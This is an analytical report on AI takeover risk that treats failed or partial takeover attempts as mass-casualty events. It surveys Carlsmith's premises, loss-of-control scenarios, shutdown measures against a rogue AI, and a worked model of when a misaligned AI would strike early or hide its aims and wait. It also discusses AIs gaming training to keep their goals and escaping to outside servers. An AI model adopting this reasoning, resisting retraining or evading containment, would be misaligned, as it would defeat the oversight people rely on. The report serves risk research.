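# Failed and partial AI takeover attempts as mass-casualty events

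## What is being compared, and why do the endpoints differ?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently deprive practically all humans of control over their future, with or without killing them. The other large danger people associate with AI and mass death is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to help them kill on a large scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, divides the worst fears in the same way, between humans weaponising powerful AI and humans losing control of it.

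Researchers usually study takeover by estimating the chance that humanity loses control for good, and misuse by estimating the chance that very many people die. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised that estimate to more than 10% a year later. In 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the baseline chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. These figures can't be compared directly to decide which problem is bigger, because the takeover estimates cover about half a century, the epidemic estimate covers a single year, and they describe different kinds of outcome.

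Suppose an AI system tries to take power and kills three million people before humans regain control. The first figure would exclude this event because humans regained control, and the second would exclude it because it covers only epidemics that humans cause. The popular shorthand "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, is too inconsistently defined to help here. According to Axios, some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

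The comparison matters because work on one danger can affect the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a possible dilemma. An operator can carry out a plan only with an AI that reliably acts on the operator's goals, so an AI aligned well enough not to take over is also one that a would-be dictator can use. The paper treats this as a trade-off that varies with context and must be studied empirically rather than proved from the concepts. Weighing the trade-off requires estimates that measure the same thing for both dangers.

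### Attempts, failures and warning shots

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment differs from incompetence, in which a system pursues the intended aim but fails to achieve it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designer wanted, but loses money because it guesses wrong about a share price.

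Misalignment can also do harm without any bid for power. In another of his examples, an AI runs an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People might die in the town without electricity. But the AI has not tried to hack into extra computers or stop engineers from removing it, and he reserves "power-seeking" for active efforts like these.

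A takeover attempt is a still narrower category, limited to actions that one or more misaligned AIs choose partly because they could lead to takeover. An AI that copies itself to an outside server to avoid retraining is seeking power, but it has attempted a takeover only if it did so partly to make takeover possible. The definition depends on why the AI acted, which investigators may find hard to establish afterwards. It is still useful, because without it every lethal malfunction would count as a failed takeover.

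A failed attempt is one after which humans regain control, whatever harm it did. A partial success is one in which the AI wins lasting control of some territory, infrastructure or computers, but not of the world. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a case near the border between the two. An AI about as clever as a very clever politician escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before someone stops it. This attempt would count as a failure if humans then won the country back, and as a partial success if the AI kept it. Carlsmith briefly considers partial successes in which humans end up sharing power with AI systems they cannot dislodge, or can dislodge only by something as drastic as shutting down the internet. He calls the situation dire and doubts it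 would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

Writers disagree about what a warning shot is. Carlsmith includes any misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems, which could be as minor as a lie in a laboratory test. Kokotajlo makes the public's reaction part of the definition, requiring an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. One reply in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* reasonably objects that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics, and that perhaps nothing will ever pass it. More basically, if a warning shot must change minds by definition, nobody can ask whether warning shots change minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from 2026, separates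 whether such an event happens from whether it leads to effective action. This report does the same, defining a warning shot as an event short of takeover that gives people evidence of the danger, whatever they do with that evidence. A failed attempt that kills a million people would normally qualify, but not if nobody ever found out that an AI was behind it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and treats it as a drastic drop in the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. The definition doesn't include a death toll, so a disaster could kill a hundred million people without being existential if the survivors rebuilt, and a bloodless takeover could be existential. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic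 AI Risks*, treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which he describes as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An estimate of existential risk would leave out most disasters that count as catastrophic on a scale like his.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard takeover chain, which comes from Carlsmith, is a series of conditions that must all hold for a misaligned AI to take over. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each condition's estimated probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold. If the first condition has a 50% chance of holding, and the second has a 20% chance once the first holds, the chance that both hold is 10%.

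His premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans on the basis of a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to show what gaining power over humans would achieve. The argument runs as follows, with 2070 as the deadline:

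1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems seek power against their designers' intentions and do great harm in the process; as a yardstick Carlsmith suggests total damage of more than $1 trillion, at 2021 prices.
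5. Some of this power-seeking scales up, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Other writers, including critics, have adopted this form. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the premises short labels such as "Power Seeking" and "Disempowerment". He also states them as unconditional claims, which makes them easier to discuss one by one but means that one can no longer simply multiply their probabilities.

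Premise 4 already describes a disaster. Its threshold of a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost Carlsmith cites for Hurricane Katrina ($160 billion) and more than the cost of Chernobyl ($770 billion), though far below that of COVID-19 in the United States alone ($16 trillion). Carlsmith stresses the large gap between this premise and premise 5, and does not think it "at all a foregone conclusion" that power-seeking which does this much damage will go on to disempower everyone. He finds it plausible that humanity will see and contain failures of growing severity, including AI systems that steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale.

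Most failed takeover attempts with large death tolls would probably occur in worlds where premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false. Those worlds add nothing to the product of the six premises' probabilities. The report's appendix restates the argument in positive terms, as a case that things will be fine, and there the same worlds count as ones where humanity avoids catastrophe. This is not an error, because "catastrophe" there means existential catastrophe. But a reader who takes the final figure as a measure of how dangerous misaligned AI is will miss every disaster that humanity survives.

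The appendix has a version of the argument with only three premises: feasibility, the difficulty of alignment, and disempowerment on an existential scale. It yields about the same final probability as the long version, but no step gives the chance of a large but survivable event. Carlsmith wrote the short version as a check on the biases that multiplication can introduce. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case each extra premise lowers the product. This second bias makes it harder to compare two dangers, because an argument with six premises may give a lower probability than one with three simply because it is longer. Carlsmith regards his product as a lower bound, since the conclusion can come true even if one of the premises is false.

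Premise 4 differs from the mass-casualty version of takeover risk in two ways. Its threshold applies to combined damage, so a thousand separate thefts and acts of sabotage by unconnected systems could reach it without any of them being a takeover attempt. The threshold is also set in dollars. Frauds and wrecked computer systems could cause a trillion dollars in losses without killing anyone, and when people do die, the number of deaths that corresponds to a trillion dollars depends heavily on the conversion used.

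Two published pairings of lives and dollars give very different death counts for the same dollar threshold. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, equates roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year with $120 billion in damages, or $12 million a death. At that rate, the $1 trillion threshold in premise 4 corresponds to about 83,000 deaths, far short of a million. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a single severity scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", begins at more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treated as an exchange rate, this is $100,000 a death, so $1 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths. Saeri and colleagues did not present it as an exchange rate, and they warn that the anchors at each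 level may not be equivalent. Even so, the two rates differ by a factor of 120, which is a good reason to count deaths directly.

### The misuse chain

The misuse chain is the series of conditions that must all hold for people to kill on a large scale with the help of AI: a person or group intends mass killing, gets useful help from an AI system, obtains a weapon and uses it, and many people die. Published versions differ mainly in how finely they divide these steps. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin reduces the chain to a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and loss of life). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it given that it exists, and that harm follows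 given the misuse.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) go further. They estimate how many actors would try a given kind of attack, how often each would try in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They apply the method to cyberattacks and measure damage in dollars, but the same structure works for deaths. Misuse can happen repeatedly, so a model of it needs a rate, whereas a permanent takeover happens at most once. Such a model also treats harm as a quantity, so it can be used to estimate the chance of more than a thousand deaths, or more than a million, while the takeover chain has only a yes-or-no endpoint.

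Misuse risk also has a baseline that takeover risk lacks, because people could start an epidemic without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked its experts to estimate the risk at the time and then the risk if AI reached certain capabilities. AI's contribution is only the difference between the two estimates.

The two chains can overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides events by whether primary responsibility lies with humans using AI as a tool or with AI systems that have their own goals, but it acknowledges that misuse can lead to misalignment failures. Axios mentions a rogue AI that develops weapons for malicious people, which belongs in both chains. An analyst who adds the two risks together must count such an event only once.

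The largest difference between the chains is still the endpoint, which is the outcome where a chain stops and whose probability it estimates. Estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic don't require the epidemic to permanently end human control of the future, and adding that condition could only lower them. Takeover estimates do include that condition. Replacing it with a minimum number of deaths would add failed attempts that kill enough people and remove takeovers that kill too few, so the estimates could rise or fall. A fair comparison needs the same endpoint for both chains, and the natural choice is a mass-casualty endpoint of at least D deaths from one event within a stated period. With D at one million, a failed takeover attempt that kills three million people would count.

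How do takeover and misuse compare when both chains end at mass casualties? A death toll also leaves out what happens afterward. After a failed takeover attempt, the survivors may still have the technology that produced it, along with damaged institutions and some new evidence. A second question is therefore whether surviving such a catastrophe makes a later takeover more or less likely.

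## How can a takeover attempt fall short and still kill many people?

A takeover attempt can fall short in several ways. People might catch an AI soon after it escapes, before it has attacked anyone, or defeat it once an attack is under way. The AI might gain lasting control of some territory or infrastructure, and humans might then contain it or tolerate it. It might set off a war between states that continues after engineers switch the AI off. The death toll depends on how far the AI gets and on what people do to stop it.

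Researchers usually discuss such events as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. A simple malfunction can also cause loss of control, so many of the events they discuss are not takeover attempts.

### What the published scenarios describe

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate the harm. They sort outcomes into three categories. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding AI wiped a production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent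 and as severe as an event can be, and their main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary of bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which set $1 billion as the threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event, and adjusted that figure for inflation.

Humanity survives in eight of the 12 concrete scenarios, which are called bounded, and goes extinct in the other four. Estimates of takeover risk leave out the bounded disasters. The split is poor evidence of how likely such disasters are, because Stix and colleagues counted what writers had chosen to describe, and two works supplied six of the 12 scenarios. Few of the bounded scenarios are takeover attempts. Only three, a theft and two pandemics, read like deliberate action by an AI against the people trying to control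 it. In one of the others, an AI causes long blackouts because it is trying to run the electricity system efficiently.

Stix and colleagues costed the eight bounded scenarios as follows:

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of an AI steal money and use it to bribe people to approve the AI's work | $3 billion | The scenario's own mention of "billions" |
| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion | One year of extra medical spending |
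| AIs cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Value of three months of undelivered electricity in the US and EU |
| An AI sets off a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Lost world output from disrupted trade |
| A security AI locks people out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US |
| An AI helps to cause a pandemic | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 |
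| People shut down an AI-run economy | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world output, as in the Great Depression |
| An AI causes a far deadlier pandemic | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each |

Only the last of these figures is based on a number of deaths, so the same category includes both an email program that makes people anxious and a plague that kills at least two billion people. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is estimated to cost less than an economic depression, although the method used for the depression doesn't depend on any deaths.

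The two pandemic figures are hard to compare with each other because Stix and colleagues based the cost of the smaller pandemic on its economic losses and the cost of the larger one on its deaths, using the legal scholar Richard Posner's value of $50,000 a life. The larger pandemic therefore costs only about eight times as much as COVID-19, although it kills at least a quarter of humanity and COVID-19 killed well under 1%. At Posner's value, a million deaths come to $50 billion, less than the $90 billion in damage they cite for Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. At the $12 million a death implied by the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures, the same million deaths would come to $12 trillion. The estimate for the conflict with China also leaves out the direct costs of the fighting.

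Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may not be a perfect proxy for severity. They chose it because cost figures are standardised and readily available, and because more severe wars, pandemics and natural disasters tend to cost more. That is a fair reason to compare a blackout and an extinction by cost, but readers can't infer a death toll from the figures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses China's emergency planning, defines an AI catastrophe partly by deaths. An event qualifies if it harms people or destroys property at least as badly as a major natural disaster would, which could mean only dozens of deaths, far fewer than a million.

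A further problem is that Stix and colleagues use a single cost estimate for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, because the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which depends on how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and how hard it is to halt the harmful process it has already started. Since both values are the same for each scenario, every scenario lies on a diagonal line in their chart, and the chart holds no more information than a list of costs.

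They consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. In a failed takeover attempt, though, either could be high while the other is very low. One AI might kill a million people in a day and be easy to switch off, while another might survive for decades on computers around the world and kill hardly anyone.

### An escape caught early

If people catch an escape early, they will probably prevent most or all of the deaths. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls this stage the "self-exfiltration window". A highly capable system has recently begun to operate independently, but it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify and has not yet built up backups elsewhere. Shutting down part of one data centre may be enough to stop it. No deaths were reported from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside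 companies' systems, though whether any of those agents were seeking power is a separate question.

People would probably recover from an AI's early escape, but it could still do serious harm. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a rogue agent that spreads malicious software from a data centre before anyone detects it and shuts it down. The software could keep doing damage after the agent was shut down, and people might die if it disabled hospitals or emergency services. He still places this incident in the mildest of his three classes because ending it would not require restrictions on critical infrastructure.

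Nobody can count on catching an AI at this stage. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers don't know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the policy research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

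### An attack begun and then defeated

An attack may keep killing people after the AI that began it has been stopped. In the $120 trillion pandemic in the table, which comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, an AI releases a lethal and highly contagious virus, and people take months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Friendly superintelligent AIs might help to design one quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Even if humans destroyed the hostile AI in the first week, a very large number of people could die afterwards.

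An attack on infrastructure would kill people less directly, as hospitals, water supplies and deliveries of food and medicine failed. In the $13.3 trillion scenario, a security AI locks human administrators out of critical systems and treats their attempts to shut it down as threats. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and resists removal. Recovery is slow because there are too few staff and many records are inaccessible, and the United States turns to foreign aid. This AI is only trying to achieve perfect security, but one trying to take over could cause the same damage.

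Gruetzemacher argues that an AI would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate at a global scale. People could contain an AI that had already spread by denying it enough of these that it could no longer act freely. They would then have to remove the AI itself, which he calls "threat neutralization", before lifting the restrictions, or the original threat would return. Hidden copies could make removal very difficult, and any that survived would be a danger later.

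He thinks society could begin to recover with the AI merely contained, but that recovery would be much easier with the AI gone. Recovery after a defeated attack therefore depends partly on how long people must keep the restrictions in place and how much harm the restrictions do.

### Deaths caused by the response

Gruetzemacher's three severity classes rank incidents by how drastic a response they warrant, not by how many people the AI has killed. Targeted measures, such as isolating a single data centre, can end a Class 0 incident. Class 1 warrants significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres or large parts of a network. Class 2 warrants a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. An AI that had killed a million people with a virus might warrant only a Class 0 response if its only copy was in one data centre.

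He expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases in which humans are about to lose power altogether. As a rule of thumb, he proposes setting the threshold for each class of response at roughly the amount of damage the response itself would do.

Stopping a takeover attempt could kill many people even if officials correctly choose the option with the lowest expected death toll. Suppose they expect a power shutdown to kill two million people, and believe that without it the AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll of doing nothing is about 800 million, so they should order the shutdown. Two million people would then die in a failed takeover attempt, even if the AI had killed nobody. In nine out of ten such cases, the AI would not have killed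 everyone even without the shutdown, but the officials could not have known that.

A deliberate attempt also calls for a longer and more harmful shutdown than an accident does. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. The breakers separate systems that are driving one another out of control, and people can reset the breakers quickly. An adversary would adapt to these, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, each staying in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. The longer verification takes, the more people the shutdown is likely to kill. Modern supply chains depend heavily on digital networks, and he warns that even a disruption lasting days could cause tremendous shocks.

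In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded in space. The pulse would do enormous damage to power supplies and other infrastructure, but nobody knows how well it would work against computers inside buildings. Vermeer adds that if the AI survived on protected machines or restored itself from backups, humans would have crippled the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it.

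Governments could also try to stop a rogue AI by shutting down the internet, which would disrupt industrial control systems, finance and public safety. A complete shutdown would be very hard to achieve, and at best it would contain the AI, leaving people to organise its removal without the internet. The last option is to release specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These would be more targeted, but they remain speculative and could get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. Governments could therefore cause many deaths and still fail to stop the AI.

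Gruetzemacher's work isn't fully independent of Vermeer's, as he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it in his own. Neither estimates how many people such measures would kill, and any precise figure would be a guess because there has been no past shutdown on this scale. But a shutdown that stopped a takeover could still kill a million people without being especially lethal. If two billion people lost reliable power, water or medical care, one death among every 2,000 of them would be enough.

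Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for the shutdown as well as for the AI. He prioritizes food supplies, medical supply chains and backup power, which would reduce deaths. He also expects leaders to act more readily if they know the public can survive the measures they order. Without such preparation, they might hesitate until the AI was harder to remove, and then need a more destructive response.

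### A conflict between states

A takeover attempt could also start a war. A government under attack may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI or a rival state is responsible, and if it blames the wrong one, its retaliation could kill far more people than the original attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on this kind of decision. Participants played senior US national security officials who had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security and recommend a response to the president.

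Governments could also mistake a defence against the AI for an attack by another state. Vermeer warns that an electromagnetic pulse would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had credibly communicated its intentions beforehand, and that nuclear-armed states might respond in kind. Less extreme measures could cause friction too. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI spread across several countries would force governments either to cooperate or to violate one another's sovereignty.

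In a war that began this way, most of the deaths could come from weapons under human command. Engineers might shut down the AI on the first day, but only the governments involved could end the fighting. Stix and colleagues treat an AI that triggers mutual bombing as a case of bounded loss of control, because they expect the consequences to be containable in most cases, or at least limited to one region. That seems more reasonable for a regional war than for a large nuclear exchange, since they cite a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture as an example of an existential catastrophe. Recovery is therefore less certain after a war between states than after most other failed attempts, even if nothing remains of the AI.

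### Sharing power with an AI that humans cannot dislodge

A takeover attempt can partly succeed, leaving the AI in control of some territory or infrastructure. Humans then either contain it there or live alongside it. The AI doesn't expand further because it lacks the means, or because it expects humans to respond too destructively if it tries. People could die in the fighting when the AI first takes control, or in later attempts to take back what it holds. The AI might also harm people who live in its territory or rely on the infrastructure it runs.

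Carlsmith's case of power-sharing is hard to classify as recoverable or unrecoverable, because it includes AI systems that humans could still dislodge by shutting down the internet. In Gruetzemacher's terms, regaining control from such a system would be "extremely costly", whereas it would be "impossible" if no available measure could work. The two may differ little in practice, because if a shutdown would kill ten million people and the AI is currently killing nobody, a government may never order one, even though it could restore human control.

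Gruetzemacher discusses a related arrangement in which people restore power but leave computer networks disconnected indefinitely to confine the AI. He thinks this could work but doubts that people would choose it unless the disaster had already come close to an existential one. The AI would probably stay hidden, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Humans would be in a stronger position than in Carlsmith's arrangement because they would impose the limits themselves, but they would have to give up much of modern life to maintain them.

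Society could rebuild its population and economy under either arrangement. But people living beside an AI they cannot remove have not regained control of whatever it holds, so it makes more sense to call this a partial success than a failure, and to leave open whether humans can recover later. Security engineering might improve their chances. Gruetzemacher argues that it can make some "impossible" situations merely "extremely costly". For example, power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

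While humans and the AI share power, the AI might strengthen its position. If Carlsmith is right that power-sharing would be unstable, it will eventually end in human recovery or in a takeover. Either way, a million deaths in the original attempt would already have made it a mass-casualty event.

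## Would an AI attempt a takeover that it would probably lose?

A takeover attempt would usually fail because the AI acted before it was strong enough to win. An AI that understood its position might prefer to hide its aims until it was stronger. If most misaligned AIs would do that, failed attempts will be rare, and the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed.

### How wide is the range between harmless and unstoppable?

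Kokotajlo, who came up with the example of an AI that gets only as far as North Korea, doubts that such events are likely. He thinks there is only a very narrow range of intelligence in which an AI could do frightening damage but still fail to take over. He also thinks an AI in that range would probably know it, and would bide its time rather than try something risky.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's estimate of takeover risk is much too low. He makes a similar argument about premise 5, the step from great damage to permanent disempowerment. He expects that few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. One reason is that the usefulness of thinking can rise sharply while its quality rises slowly. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might get nowhere on a problem that a million hours of work by 14-year-olds would solve.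 AI systems could cross a similar threshold in a weekend, after a long period of less dramatic progress. Soares gives premise 5 a probability of 95% if the first four premises hold, which leaves a 5% chance that a disaster on this scale stops short of disempowering practically everyone. He doubts that society would respond well even in that case.

Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, and has considered revising his estimate for premise 5 because the two kinds of disaster may be closely linked. But he isn't convinced that dangerous abilities arrive all at once. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and engineers needed time to build ones that could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the Atlantic. An AI that could almost build a world-conquering technology might be able to build something less powerful but still very destructive.

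The top of the band also depends on how well humans can defend themselves. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that slightly weaker AIs would already exist when the first superintelligent AI arrived, and developers could have used them to improve cybersecurity and test the systems that monitor newer models. These defences would make takeover harder and so widen the band, unless they made mass killing harder to the same degree.

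The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that the band looks narrow only if the AI has to do something like seize a country. He thinks it is much wider if the AI only has to kill many people or frighten those who hear about it. He suggests comparing AIs with humans, since far more people are capable of killing than of conquering a country. This objection is especially strong for mass-casualty events, because an AI could be able to kill a million people well before it could take over. Killing that many would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive to fight it.

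Christiano also doubts that every AI would work towards the same plan. He expects AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. He puts only a 10–20% chance on AIs being so united in wanting to take over that the only frightening event people could see is a failed takeover attempt. He thinks it more likely that developers will gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient treachery remains.

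His reply is a good reason to expect alarming incidents, but a weaker reason to expect failed takeovers. An AI soldier that deserts may not want to rule the world. And if developers do end up with only patient AIs, those AIs are the least likely to attempt a takeover they expect to lose.

An AI's abilities could also be uneven. It might design a lethal virus better than any human biologist and still badly misjudge how governments would respond. It might not understand that it runs on a particular set of machines, and so fail to make backups or protect the data centre it depends on. An AI like this could do enormous damage and still lose because someone cut its power. Kokotajlo's first claim is therefore doubtful for mass killing, and the case against expecting failed attempts rests mainly on his second claim, that an AI in the band would wait.

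### The choice to wait

Kokotajlo makes an exception for an AI with little to gain from waiting. Such an AI might try to escape and conquer the world even though it knew it had only a 1% chance of succeeding, and get part of the way before failing. He gave something like this about a 5% chance of happening.

An AI might attempt a takeover that it would probably lose because it might have little to gain by waiting. Further training could change its goals, its developers could replace it with a better model, or a different AI could take over first. Humans might not care whether one unintelligible goal had replaced another, but for the AI, losing its goal could be as bad as being defeated.

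A simple calculation shows when these dangers would make an early attempt rational. Count a successful takeover as worth 1 to the AI, and count both a failed attempt and replacement as worth 0. Four numbers then determine what it should do:

- p0 is its chance of success if it tries now.
- p1 is its chance of success if it tries later.
- q is the chance that it survives until then with its aims intact.
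- b is the value it puts on never trying at all.

Trying now is worth p0. Waiting is worth q × p1, because the AI has to survive and then succeed. An immediate attempt is best when p0 is greater than both q × p1 and b.

Suppose an AI would have a 60% chance of success later, but only a 10% chance of lasting that long with its aims intact. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If it has an 8% chance of success now, it should try now, provided that b is below 0.08. Trying would not be a mistake, even though 92% of such attempts would fail.

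The AI's chance of surviving unchanged strongly affects how bad the odds can be before it prefers to wait. The table is based on a constant p1 of 0.6 and the assumption that never trying is worth less than waiting.

| Chance of surviving with aims intact (q) | Value of waiting | An attempt now is better if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.54 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 85% |
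| 10% | 0.06 | 94% |

Kokotajlo's claim that an AI in the band would wait is therefore most plausible when q is high. If q is low, even a rational AI may attempt a takeover that it would probably lose. The later odds also matter, because p1 could be lower than p0 if human defences improved faster than the AI did.

Nobody knows what q would be for a real system. One theory is that an AI that understands its training could protect its aims by giving whatever answers its trainers reward. Its performance would then no longer depend on its aims, so training would not systematically change them. But training would not preserve them either, and they might drift as a side effect of other changes. If each round of retraining had a 50% chance of leaving the AI's aims intact, q would be 12.5% after three rounds.

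The AI might be able to prevent this drift by manipulating its own training. If AIs learn to protect their aims before they have any realistic chance of taking over, they can wait. If they learn it afterwards, the first takeover attempt could be hurried and badly prepared.

However, replacement might not be a total loss for an AI, because its successor could share some of its aims. If the AI in the example valued being replaced at 0.03 instead of 0, waiting would be worth 0.06 + (0.9 × 0.03), or 0.087, so the AI would no longer attempt a takeover now. In the extreme case, each generation of AIs would value a later generation's takeover as much as its own, and weaker AIs would wait for stronger ones to try. That would require strong solidarity between systems trained at different times, perhaps by competing companies.

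### What else could change the AI's decision?

Much of the older writing about takeover leaves out this trade-off. Carlsmith explains why in the 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky usually had in mind an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly need to consider failure, and even a slight preference for more power could be enough to motivate it. When success is uncertain, the AI's decision depends on how bad failure would be for it and how much better takeover would be than its best peaceful alternative.

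For an AI with modest aims, the peaceful alternative could be almost as good as takeover, which would put b close to 1 in the calculation. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. He argues that even a 1% risk of humans shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip would make the plan less appealing. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might place almost no value on everything humans would ever allow it, so even a tiny chance of success could be worth taking.

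A reader's comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that even an AI with unlimited aims would often do better by lawful means. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. War is expensive by comparison, other AIs might help the humans fight back, and an AI that lost could be shut down completely. This argument seems right for an AI with legal rights and a secure future, but less convincing for one that cannot keep what it earns and expects its developers to retrain it next month. Another reader guesses that misaligned AIs would value the best peaceful option at close to zero, because their values would barely overlap with ours.

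Developers could try to raise b by offering a misaligned AI some of what it wants in return for cooperation. The AI would have to believe the offer, and humans would have to be able to provide something it valued. In the worked example, an offer worth 0.1 would be enough, since trying now is worth 0.08 and waiting is worth 0.06. An AI with a 60% chance of taking over immediately would need an offer worth more than 0.6. Smaller offers are therefore enough to prevent the attempts that are most likely to fail, and offers could reduce the number of failed attempts without preventing many successful ones.

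The example also assumes that failure is no worse for the AI than replacement. If the AI valued failure at −0.05, trying now would be worth only 0.08 − (0.92 × 0.05), or about 0.03, and it would wait. It would also wait at any other value below about −0.02. An AI that disliked risk would also tend to prefer a modest but certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result, but if it expected to be replaced whatever it did, it would have no safe option.

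An AI may also have inhibitions, which Carlsmith defines as objections to the actions it would have to take to gain power. A very powerful AI could probably find a route that avoided them. A weaker one might be able to succeed only by deceiving people or hacking into data centres, so even fairly crude training against such behaviour might stop it. Inhibitions would therefore make attempts by weaker AIs less common, but they could also make those attempts deadlier on average, since the AIs that went ahead would tend to be those with the fewest objections to harming people.

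A short time horizon can make an AI either less or more likely to attempt a takeover now. If it cares only about finishing a task in the next ten minutes, a takeover that lasts months is useless to it. If its horizon is long enough for an immediate attempt but too short for a long wait, it will be more inclined to try early. Suppose an AI has an 8% chance of success now and a 20% chance of surviving until its odds improve to 60%. Waiting gives it a 12% chance overall, so it would wait. If it valued a later takeover only half as much as an immediate one, waiting would be worth the same to it as a 6% chance now, and it would try immediately.

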